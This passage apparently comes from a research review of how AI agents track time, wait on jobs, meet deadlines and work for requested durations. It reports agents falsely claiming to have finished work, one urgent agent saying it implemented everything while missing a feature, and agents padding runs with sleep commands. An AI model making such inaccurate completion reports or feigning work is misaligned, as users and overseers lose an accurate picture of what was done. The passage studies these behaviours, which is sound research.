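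All the rules in the study depend on time, so the study can't show whether models would be better at remembering a rule that doesn't, such as not drinking alcohol with a certain tablet. If they forgot that rule just as often, the problem would be a general failure to apply earlier instructions, not one specific to time.

### Plans for a date that has passed

An agent can also know today's date and still give advice suited to an earlier one. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who return to a conversation after an appointment, such as a visa interview or a medical check-up. In one case, a user with a check-up booked for 6 May returns on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The saved notes include the booking and instructions for preparing, but don't record whether the user went.

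Four of the five models showed their reasoning, and they checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations after the date had passed. The judges could classify 92 of the replies that followed a clock check, and 42 of those still treated the appointment as upcoming.

When the models had a clock reading or the current date, they wrote in 342 of 346 reasoning traces that the appointment had passed, but 116 of those traces were followed by advice that treated it as still to come. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of these 116 replies, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so the error is not inherent to language models.

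The mistake was no less common after a longer absence. When the harness supplied a clock reading before the model replied, 18 of 93 replies treated the appointment as still upcoming after a 30-day absence, and 30 of 93 did after 120 days. The saved notes may partly explain these errors. They included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day, and the returning user also asked about tonight. A model that takes the old "tonight" to mean the current evening will treat the plan as current, however old it is. Other notes or a different question might have caused fewer errors.

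*TIME* (2026) presents 77 dialogue scenarios, some of which require a model to revise its assumptions after a long gap or notice an implausible timestamp. According to Su and colleagues, its scoring credits awareness in either the reasoning or the reply. By that standard, the 116 replies would have counted as successes, although their advice was useless to the user.

These studies use different measures, but together they suggest that models do better when the harness does more of the inference for them:

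| What the harness supplied | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps (Cheng and colleagues) | Best model just above 55% agreement with people | No model above 65% |
| Elapsed time (*Before You Continue*) | 33.2% of violations caught | 62.6% |
| Current date (Su and colleagues) | 60% of replies treat the appointment as upcoming | 24% |
| A note that the date has passed (Su and colleagues) | 59% of replies treat the appointment as upcoming | 0% |

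The note in the last row states the conclusion, so the model only has to act on it. A harness can generate such a note for a calendar entry, but it can't easily do so for a hotel price without knowing how quickly those prices change. The note also led to a different problem, in that just over half the replies that followed it contained words associated with completion, as if the user had attended the event, although some of these were only hedged mentions.

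Some errors persist after the model has read a clock, so a missing clock can't explain them. The results fit better with the idea that models have no stable sense of duration.

### Pauses in AI Village

In AI Village, a project run by AI Digest (2026), several agents work together on computers towards shared goals. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used its logs to study how well agents estimate time. With timestamps, the agents accurately reported how long they had worked. Across 6,070 pauses in which an agent chose to stay idle, the typical gap between the estimated and actual time more than doubled.

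This difference is expected if agents judge time partly from text, since a pause produces no text. But the summary doesn't give the size of the error before it doubled, or show whether agents overestimate or underestimate how long they have waited. The pauses also may not be typical, because in one message the organisers urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep performing actions on their projects.

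### Waiting for outside processes

Agents also have to wait for builds, downloads and emails. Each time an agent checks on one, the model processes the conversation again, which uses tokens. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an agent that was building and timing a Rust program with a command tool that could return before the work was done. When it did, the agent had to make another model call just to keep waiting. The revised tool waits for up to 180 seconds by default and checks on the command without calling the model.

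In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built 100 web tasks, such as watching a share price until it reaches a target, and measured how much a better way of waiting can save. One version of the agent could sleep for as many seconds as it chose. The other had a tool that monitored the page and called the model only when something changed.

Agents with the sleep command slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or not at all. For GPT-5.4, the results were:

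| | Sleep | Watching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Median cost, tasks of up to 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost, tasks of up to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |

On the longer tasks, most failures with the sleep command happened because the agent gave up before the event. On the shorter ones, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped after correctly noting that nothing had happened yet, apparently because it treated a few checks as enough. Frequent checking did lead to faster responses on the longer tasks, where the median delay after the event was 38.9 seconds with sleep and 54.8 seconds with the watching tool.

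Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* reports a larger effect from a system that chooses when to check, adjusts the interval and resets the agent after each check so its context doesn't fill up. Success rose from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks. These percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the samples were probably small.

Agents can choose better waiting times when they get feedback. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, had four models wait for simulated jobs on a computer cluster that took 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average. After each round, the model learned how many checks it had made and how long the job had taken in total. The researchers scored each attempt as

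$$n\,e^{d/T}$$

where $n$ is the number of checks, $T$ is how long the job took and $d$ is the delay before the agent found out that it had finished. A perfect score is 1.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them, while GPT-5.1 chose good wait times from the start. Qwen3-next always slept for 60 seconds. A 60-second wait scores 1.1 on a 55-second job and 2.0 on a 35-second job, so Qwen3-next did fairly well only because all the jobs were short. The models were prompted to start with a cautious wait and then reduce it, so the learning is less impressive than it looks.

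A job that takes longer than expected may be slow or stuck. To tell which, an agent needs to know how long it has waited and how long such a job normally takes. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 first thought a script was still running, then suspected that either the script was slow or the terminal was stuck, and tried to cancel the script. The terminal was stuck for 82 minutes.

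An agent that tries to cancel a job can also shut itself down by mistake. In two Claude Code runs from the same study, the agent tried to stop a script by searching the running processes for the script's name. That name also appeared in the command that had started the agent, so the agent stopped itself too. None of these studies measures how often agents cancel jobs that were merely slow, which would require knowing how long each cancelled job would have taken.

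## Adapting to deadlines and urgency

To finish its own work by a deadline, an agent needs to know how much time is left and change what it does as that time runs down. When it waits for a build, it only has to notice when the build ends.

A model can work faster when told "please hurry" or "137 seconds left", but only the second prompt includes the remaining time. The model can hurry by writing less, without knowing how long it has been working. Evidence that a model tracks a deadline would have to show its behaviour changing as the remaining time shrinks.

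### Asking for a quick answer

Wang and colleagues tested how urgent wording affected the six models from their duration test. They asked 2,017 questions about everyday science, school mathematics and graduate-level science, with and without added text such as "Time is running out! I need your response immediately!!!" The models answered every question five times in each form. There was no time limit.

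| Questions | Average change in response length | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (everyday science) | −10.6% | −0.4 to +0.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −8.4% | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | −5.5% | +0.2 to +4.1 |

Qwen2.5-72B shortened its answers the most, by 21% on OpenBookQA, while Llama-3.1-8B's answers on the same benchmark got 1% longer. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier questions. On GPQA Diamond, three models gained between 3 and 4 points, perhaps because they did less unproductive reasoning. That set has only 198 questions, so a 4-point gain is about eight more correct answers.

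Wang and colleagues call this adjustment "temporal empathy", but they also suggest that models may simply associate "quick" with "brief". The small size of the cuts fits this simpler explanation. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, shortened its GPQA answers from about 6,850 tokens to 6,330. At 50 tokens a second, a user who urgently needed an answer would wait 127 seconds instead of 137.

Training can tie phrases about urgency to specific token budgets. *Engagement Process* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on problems that pair a token budget with a sentence about time. For example, a budget of 1,000 tokens comes with "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately." This could teach a model how much to shorten an urgent answer, but not how much time has passed.

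Urgent wording can also do harm. In a test with three small programs, subaud told some Claude Code subagents that a customer demo was "tomorrow morning" and that they had limited time, and told others that there was no rush. A reviewing model that did not know which version was which found that every urgent version had bugs its unhurried counterpart avoided. One urgent version lacked a required feature, although the agent reported implementing everything.

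The urgent runs did not reliably save time either. In the second round they were slower on all three programs, taking 300 seconds instead of 63, 720 instead of 384, and 420 instead of 240. Six urgent runs are too few to measure the effect, but they illustrate how a poor forecast can make a deadline harmful. Even by their own estimates, which were far too long, the agents had enough time to prepare for a demo the next day without cutting corners.

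### BombRush

In Wang and colleagues' third experiment, BombRush, the model moves through an eight-by-eight grid, one cell at a time, to reach a hidden bomb before it explodes. Walls block some cells. Before each move, the model receives a map, the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left. It then writes out its reasoning and chooses a direction.

The game starts with 300 seconds and deducts time for every token the model writes. The researchers set the deduction separately for each model, based on how much it wrote in a version without a time limit, so that wordy models would not lose automatically. The deduction ranged from 0.005 seconds per token for QwQ-32B to 0.166 for Qwen2.5-72B.

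In the version without a time limit, the target is a treasure. In the hardest version, the bomb moves, and the model has to give up a move each time it checks where the bomb is. Each model played each version 100 times.

| Model | Success: treasure | Success: bomb | Success: moving bomb | Tokens per move: treasure | Tokens per move: bomb | Tokens per move: moving bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
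| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 89% | 73% | 238 | 287 | 260 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 85% | 66% | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67% | 78% | 74% | 580 | 673 | 660 |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 96% | 90% | 2,472 | 2,624 | 2,646 |

All four models wrote more per move with a time limit than without one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the harder task. Their evidence of adaptation is that Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as the countdown fell during a game, while their reasoning length stayed stable in the treasure version. Qwen2.5-72B barely changed, but it was already writing only about 60 tokens per move.

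The models were under little time pressure when the bomb was stationary. Each of Llama-3.3-70B's moves used about 12 seconds, so the 20 moves the game allowed would take roughly 240 of its 300 seconds. Neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-72B ran out of time in any of these games. When the bomb moved and the game allowed 30 moves, running out of time became the main cause of failure and ended 10% to 30% of games.

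The models' reasoning also suggests that they could recognize urgency without connecting it to the time their own writing took. With the stationary bomb, Llama-3.3-70B mentioned urgency in 64% of its reasoning texts but mentioned that shorter reasoning would save time in only 2%. QwQ-32B made that connection in 7% of its texts with the stationary bomb and 51% with the moving one.

The game displayed the remaining time before every move, so BombRush tests whether models use a countdown rather than whether they can keep track of the time themselves.

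### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate with and without a countdown. One agent played a hiring manager and the other a job candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, including salary, location and holidays, and each had a private table showing how many points every option was worth. An agent could accept the latest proposal, make a new one, or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

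The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate spoken conversation, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. In the control condition, they saw the time limit once, at the start. In the other condition, every message from their counterpart also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left".

These are the deal rates for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations for each figure:

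| Time limit | Told the limit at the start | Also given a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Overall, the countdown raised the number of deals from 12 in 300 to 97 in 300. The agents used about the same number of words in both conditions, and their opening offers were worth about the same. The main difference was that they accepted 4.5% of proposals with the countdown and 0.6% without it.

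The agents in the control condition could have estimated most of the elapsed time by counting words, since an average message of 93 words used 37 seconds. They could not see how long the models took to generate the messages, but they could still have used a rough running total to tell that the end was near.

Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total. The same model then reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the five negotiations that ended without a deal, an agent chose to walk away.

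This rules out the explanations that the model negotiated too poorly to reach a deal or needed more messages than the deadline allowed. The timed negotiations in the control condition lasted 6.7 messages on average, and five were enough under a message limit. Five messages of 93 words each take just over three minutes to speak, so they would fit within even the shortest time limit if generation was quick.

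The difference between the results with a time limit and with a message limit does not prove that the model failed because it misjudged elapsed time. A message limit is easier to follow because an agent can count messages in the transcript, and a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one. A message limit may also make the end of the negotiation more prominent in the agent's reasoning.

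### Countdowns, reminders and urgency

In another condition, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" in every message, starting when the deadline was still minutes away. The agents reached more deals with this warning than with the countdown, although the warning didn't include the time remaining.

An agent can respond to this message by settling early, without tracking time. Settling early scores well on deal rate, because a deal in the first minute counts as much as one in the last second. A task in which waiting brought better offers would show whether the agents could also judge when to stop waiting.

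In May 2026 the researchers tried two more changes. One repeated the original time limit in every message without saying how much was left, and the other told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. Results from the same model had drifted between months, so the researchers ran new control and countdown conditions alongside each change. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, from the matching control.

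| Model | Limit repeated | Countdown, same batch | Told to track time | Countdown, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Repeating the limit helped much less than a countdown, so the countdown did more than remind agents that a deadline existed. GPT-5.1-chat-latest benefited more from an instruction to track time than from an accurate countdown, so it could evidently act on a deadline without a clock but did not do so by default. Its higher deal rate does not show that its time estimates were right, because thinking about time before every action could have the same effect as an urgency message.

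The same instruction could make GPT-5-mini perform much worse. When the researchers removed the deduction for speech, the model closed 98%, 98% and 95% of deals at the three time limits in the control condition, but only 21%, 52% and 60% when instructed to track time.

The countdown significantly raised the average deal rate in only five of ten model configurations. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, had the highest deal rate both without the countdown (44.7%) and with it (72%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in either condition, so its results are little evidence of how it handles time.

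GPT-5 had a different problem. It generated about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message and averaged only 2.5 messages per negotiation, which left little chance to reach a deal regardless of the countdown. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a similar result from Gaia2, an agent benchmark with a simulated clock, where models scored lower on time-sensitive scenarios at higher reasoning effort.

Sehgal and colleagues did not test people under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many deals people would close if they heard the time limit once and had no watch.

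### Budgets in seconds

Most of the time in a negotiation is spent on the messages. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models budgets in seconds that covered both writing and waiting for tools.

In the first experiment, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters played four text adventure games with a delay per action of zero, about 2, about 10 or about 50 seconds. With no delay, smaller models could do better than larger ones by making more moves. In the game *Detective*, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models when the budget was 50 to 120 seconds. With a 50-second delay, the largest model consistently did best, because a ten-minute budget then allows at most 12 actions however fast the model is, and the quality of each action matters more.

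A model with a deadline should think longer before each action when its tools are slow and act more often when they are fast. The time budget alone doesn't show how fast the tools are, so the model also needs information about how long its actions are taking.

For mathematics and science questions, Ma and colleagues gave the models a timer tool that returned the elapsed seconds. They measured how long an answer normally took, then set budgets from 0.75 to 3 times that duration and counted late answers as wrong. These are the results with the tightest budget:

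| Model | On time: AIME | On time: GPQA Diamond | On time: MATH | Used the timer: AIME | Used the timer: GPQA Diamond | Used the timer: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 48% | 34% | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 43% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 36% | 48% | 53% | 94% | 66% |
| TimelyLM-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | 53% | 52% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

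AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 usually did not check the timer on GPQA Diamond and MATH, so it had no measurement of elapsed time. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every problem but still finished only a third of the AIME problems in time.

TimelyLM-8B is the researchers' attempt to train this skill. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a million worked solutions in which a larger model used a timer under various budgets. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, with this reward:

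$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is late} \\ r_f & \text{if it is on time but wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if it is on time and correct} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_f$ is a fixed reward for a properly formatted answer on time, $r$ is the reward for accuracy, $t$ is the time taken and $T_{\max}$ is the budget. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a bonus for using the available time. A correct answer at half the budget gets 71% of this bonus and one at 90% gets 99%, so the model gains almost nothing by using the last 10% of the budget. The researchers also scaled the reported generation time up or down to imitate slower or faster computers, which discourages the model from relying on one fixed speed.

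The fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. On its own, it raised the on-time rates to 47% on AIME, 48% on GPQA Diamond and 56% on MATH, so reinforcement learning added nothing on MATH. The AIME percentages match a set of 30 problems, so reinforcement learning would have added two problems there. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a time limit reversed much of the gain from fine-tuning, lowering the on-time rates to 33%, 46% and 48%.

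Accuracy under the tight budget also rose, from 27% to 33% on AIME, from 20% to 36% on GPQA Diamond and from 42% to 52% on MATH. TimelyLM-8B wrote longer reasoning when it had more time, while the untrained Qwen models' reasoning hardly changed in length. It still missed nearly half of its deadlines at the tightest budget. Its score in the text game *Zork1* rose from 2.3 to 27.5, but it had trained on all four test games, so it may have learned the games instead of how to manage time.

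### Environments that keep moving

Some tasks have no single deadline, but the situation changes while the model thinks. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games like this, where the player crosses a busy road, steers a snake or helps a partner cook. The game advances after a fixed number of tokens. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

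An agent that reasoned at length with DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. In one example, the agent planned from an outdated position and steered the snake into a wall. An agent using the faster DeepSeek-V3 kept up but planned badly, and its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

Wen and colleagues combined the two agents. One model plans continuously, and the other reads the unfinished plan and the latest state of the game just before each action is due. The combined system's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the game sped up. It also beat both single agents when the researchers used real time, although each step of the game then lasted six minutes.

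Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose for itself when to think and when to act. They compared different training methods on variants of Snake:

| Training | Game advances every 200 tokens | Every 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In games that wait for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| In games that keep moving | 0.56 | 0.55 |
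| New game states also appear during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Speed also increases gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Practice in moving games made the biggest difference at the higher speed. At the lower speed, showing the model new states while it reasoned helped almost as much. On a variant of Snake that the model had not trained on, the full method scored 0.89 at the lower speed and 0.60 at the higher one. Both studies mostly measured time in tokens, so a model could learn how much to write between moves without learning how long a second is.

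### Missing information or failure to use it

With a countdown and the longest time limit, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 56% of timed negotiations, compared with 98% to 100% under message limits. If models missed deadlines only because they lacked time information, these rates should be close. The comparison is rough, because long messages use up time but not turns. But the urgency message worked better than the countdown while giving less information, so much of the remaining problem was that the model did not decide to settle when the countdown showed little time left.

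Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also conclude that access to time information is not enough, citing studies in which agents fail despite having timestamps. Missing information does cause some failures, since agents did better when they were given a countdown or shown new game states while reasoning. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had checked the timer before giving its late answers on AIME, and Ma and colleagues reduced such failures by training a model on examples of how to act on the timer reading.

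A harness could show agents a countdown and also tell them to settle or wrap up when little time is left. Sehgal and colleagues gave agents either the countdown or the urgent message, so their results do not show whether combining them would work better. Sending the urgent message only in the last minute would test this, and would also show how much of the message's success came from making agents hurry from the start.

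## Working for a requested length of time

An agent with a one-hour deadline can finish in ten minutes and still meet it. But if the user asks it to work for an hour, it fails if it stops after ten minutes or continues for two hours. To follow such a request, which is called duration-following, the agent has to find more useful work after it has a first answer and stop on time even if it could do more.

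### Agents that stop early

Agents were already stopping early in 2025. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave six models up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers, work that takes an expert at least several days. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Most claims to have finished must have been wrong, since none of those five models had an average score above 13.2%.

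The researchers then removed the agents' ability to end a run and prompted them to work piece by piece:

| Model | Score when free to stop | Score when made to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Scores rose for the two models that tended to stop early and fell for the one that didn't. The prompts changed along with the stopping rule, so the scores don't show how much the extra time contributed. More time alone did little for o1, which scored only 26.0% with a 36-hour limit.

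Later agents also stopped early. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had up to 10 hours to improve a language model through further training, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours.

The lack of a clock can't explain all of this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had several days to write a conference paper and could check the time and their spending at any point. Both spent less than half of their budget for model calls. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing agent had rejected the paper again. The researchers suspect that the agents learned from human data how much can be done in a few hours and don't recognise that they could revise a paper hundreds of times in that period. This explanation would be consistent with agents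 imitating human time scales, but the researchers did not test it.

Restarting an agent doesn't reliably keep it working for the requested time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that were optimising code for a graphics processor and repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite restarts and prompts to continue. Restarted agents resumed the conversation in which they had decided to stop, and mostly decided to stop again. In a follow-up to the paper-writing experiment, a loop restarted GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it stopped early. Sol kept going but spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

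When nobody mentions time, agents seem to stop after a certain amount of text. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studied coding agents that wrote programs to play games and were not told about any budget or deadline. Unless they had already solved the game, most stopped when the transcript reached a length typical of the model. Clock readings appeared in 95 of 101 audited sessions, but only one agent reasoned about the time of day, and it did not do so to decide when to stop.

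### Asking for a specific duration

None of these agents were told to use all of their time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents that instruction by adding "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a duration, to the end of each task prompt in the AgentTime suite. They also told the agents to do the task as well as they could in that time.

Each agent did every task three times, in fresh sessions, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so that an agent would have too little time in one run and too much in another. Requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Agents could work past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended runs at twice the task's longest request. The researchers excluded seven runs that Fable 5.1 had refused within 30 seconds, which left 1,991.

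A run counted as on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the request:

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Too short | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Too long | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in runtime for a 16-fold longer request | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

If a user asked for an hour of work, a typical miss by Fable would be to stop after about 21 minutes or almost three hours. A typical miss by Astra would be to stop after 51 or 71 minutes.

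The on-time share makes Astra look worse than it is, because a 5% margin on a short request is only a few seconds. On the 18 exam questions for which the paper lists every runtime, Astra was typically about 9 seconds late when asked for 75 seconds, 10 seconds late when asked for 5 minutes, and 12 seconds late when asked for 20 minutes, so it missed the 4-second margin on the shortest request but easily met the one-minute margin on the longest. An agent would be late by a roughly constant amount like this if it worked until a clock reading showed that the time was up and then wrote its answer. Across the full suite, 226 of Astra's 247 misses were overruns, most of them on the shortest requests.

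### How runtime changes with the request

The within-task slope measures how much an agent's runtime responds to the request. It is the $\beta$ in

$$\log T_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta \log D_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the $j$th duration requested for task $i$, $T_{ij}$ is how long the agent worked and $\alpha_i$ is a separate level for each task. The slope works like the compression exponent for forecasts, with 0 for no response to the request and 1 for a proportional one. For Fable, 16 times the requested time gives $16^{0.24} \approx 1.9$ times the runtime.

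The separate levels matter because the researchers requested longer times for harder tasks. An agent that ignored every request would still work longer on those tasks, so a single line fitted to all the runs would make it look responsive. For Fable, that line has a slope of 0.59.

Fable was late on 79% of the shortest requests, with a median runtime of 1.8 times the requested time, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, with a median of 0.3 times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that this resembles Vierordt's law, which says that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. But they think it happens simply because Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever time the user requests.

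Open-ended work, where an agent can always optimise or build more, is an exception. Fable's slope was 0.77 on five benchmarks of this kind and 0.16 on the other 13. On one programming-contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. All three runs were far too short, but each lasted between 30% and 41% of the requested time, so Fable was evidently taking the request into account.

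*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Its 26 engineering tasks have no pass mark and full time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The researchers varied the limit from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of every limit. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of it and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%, whether the limit was minutes or hours. The limit allowed the Claude models to finish early, but an agent that stops at a steady share of its time over a 128-fold range is almost certainly relating its work to that time.

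The instruction in AgentTime may have contributed to Fable's overruns. In it, the user asks for both a set duration and the best possible result, which conflict when a task needs twenty minutes and the user asks for one minute of work. Fable may have put the result first. The researchers used only one wording, so it isn't known whether Fable would stop on time if told to hand in unfinished work.

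They also ran each combination of agent, task and duration only once, so the result for any single task could be due to chance. The averages are more reliable, with a 95% interval of 2.68 to 2.99 for Fable's typical deviation. Serving speed also adds variation, because the runs went through subscriptions, direct API access and an intermediary called OpenRouter. If a slow connection stretches all three runs of a task by the same factor, it raises $\alpha_i$ and leaves the slope unchanged, but if the speed differs between those runs, the slope can change too.

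### Separating the model from the harness

Fable ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so the harness could have caused the difference between them. An earlier post about AgentTime, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, reported that Claude Code keeps running until it thinks it has solved the task, while Codex often stops at a certain time.

To separate the two influences, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put each model in the other's harness. They used 18 exam questions and 16 longer tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes, and compared 98 runs per model in each harness. These are the within-task slopes:

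| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model within the same harness moves the slope by about 0.7, compared with about 0.15 for changing the harness with the same model. If the requested time were 16 times as long, Astra would run almost nine times as long even in Claude Code, while Fable would run less than twice as long in Codex. Sol's results fit this pattern, since Sol follows requests much less closely than Astra even though both run in Codex.

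The harness affects how long the agents work. Fable took longer in Codex than in Claude Code in 84 of 98 cases, by a median factor of 1.7 across all 98, and wrote more on the exam questions. Its accuracy did not improve, with 43 of 54 question runs answered correctly in Codex and 48 in Claude Code. Astra finished on time in 27% of its runs in Claude Code, compared with 61% of the corresponding runs in Codex.

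The swapped runs all went through OpenRouter, which could explain part of the change. When the researchers repeated 35 of Fable's question runs in Claude Code through OpenRouter, its typical deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95, about as much as it had with the move to Codex. Its slope rose by only 0.06, so comparing slopes is safer. The swapped runs also didn't include the open-ended benchmarks, where Fable responds most to the requested time, and the gap between the models might be smaller there.

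### A 75-second request that took 15 minutes

Fable's run on the graduate-level chemistry question was part of this swap. Fable reasoned for ten minutes, eight times the requested 75 seconds, before it first looked at the clock. At its usual 80 tokens a second, that would be around 48,000 tokens.

Fable's counting from that first clock reading explains only part of the overrun. It took about another five minutes to answer, which was four times the requested period even by its own count. When asked the same question in Codex with longer requested times, it took 18.7 minutes when asked to work for 5, and 9.5 minutes when asked to work for 20. The difficulty of the question seems to have affected the time taken much more than the requested length did.

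This was one of the two hardest questions the researchers had picked because Fable had already missed a request on them. On those two, Fable first checked the clock between 35 seconds and 10 minutes into the run in Claude Code, and between 4 and 11 minutes in Codex.

### Filling the time

An agent can also run for exactly the requested time but do no work for much of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts of on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. They counted an agent as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was running.

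By that rule, Astra counted as working in only 11 of 49 runs. In 24 it re-checked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command. Sol slept in 3 of 13 on-time runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs counted as working, but four runs are too few to conclude that Fable doesn't pad its time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, Fable had an answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

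Re-checking can be useful, so only sleeping is clear evidence of idle time. Astra slept in 14 (9%) of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, a total that includes exam questions and early or late runs. Most of the longer tasks they reviewed came from three benchmarks, so the rate could differ for other work.

Sleeping may be a sensible response to a poor request. If an agent is told to spend twenty minutes on a multiple-choice question and is sure of the answer after one minute, it can ignore the instruction, repeat its checks or wait. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think that a fast reply is better on such questions and that using the full period makes sense for open-ended work. A user who pays for an hour of optimisation would at least want to know if the agent worked for twenty minutes and then paused. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether agents tell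 users that they finished early or waited.

### Whether more time improves the work

In AgentTime, asking agents to work longer usually did not improve their results. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but agents scored the same with both requests on 62% to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent, and higher with the longest on only 23% to 25%. Fable's results provide little evidence about the value of extra time, because it hardly worked longer when asked to. Astra worked about 12 times longer and scored higher on 23% of tasks.

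Scores also fell on roughly one task in seven. Some of these falls are probably chance differences between single runs, and some of the rises must be too. But an agent that passes a pass-or-fail task with the short request can't score higher with the longer one, and 52 of the 222 tasks are exam questions that the agents mostly got right. Extra time may have helped a great deal on one desktop-computer task, where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

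On harder tasks with no pass mark, Cole and colleagues found that every model they ran at several time limits scored higher with more time. Each doubling of the limit added about 5 points out of 100 for the two GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. The researchers had rejected tasks that leading agents already did well, which left more room for improvement than in AgentTime.

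A longer stated limit can improve the work even if the agent doesn't use the extra time. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the same task, with the same tools. With eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet 38 of the 48 eight-hour aircraft runs and 40 of the 48 eight-hour storm-surge runs finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped working on the aircraft after about an hour, so it seems to have planned a smaller job.

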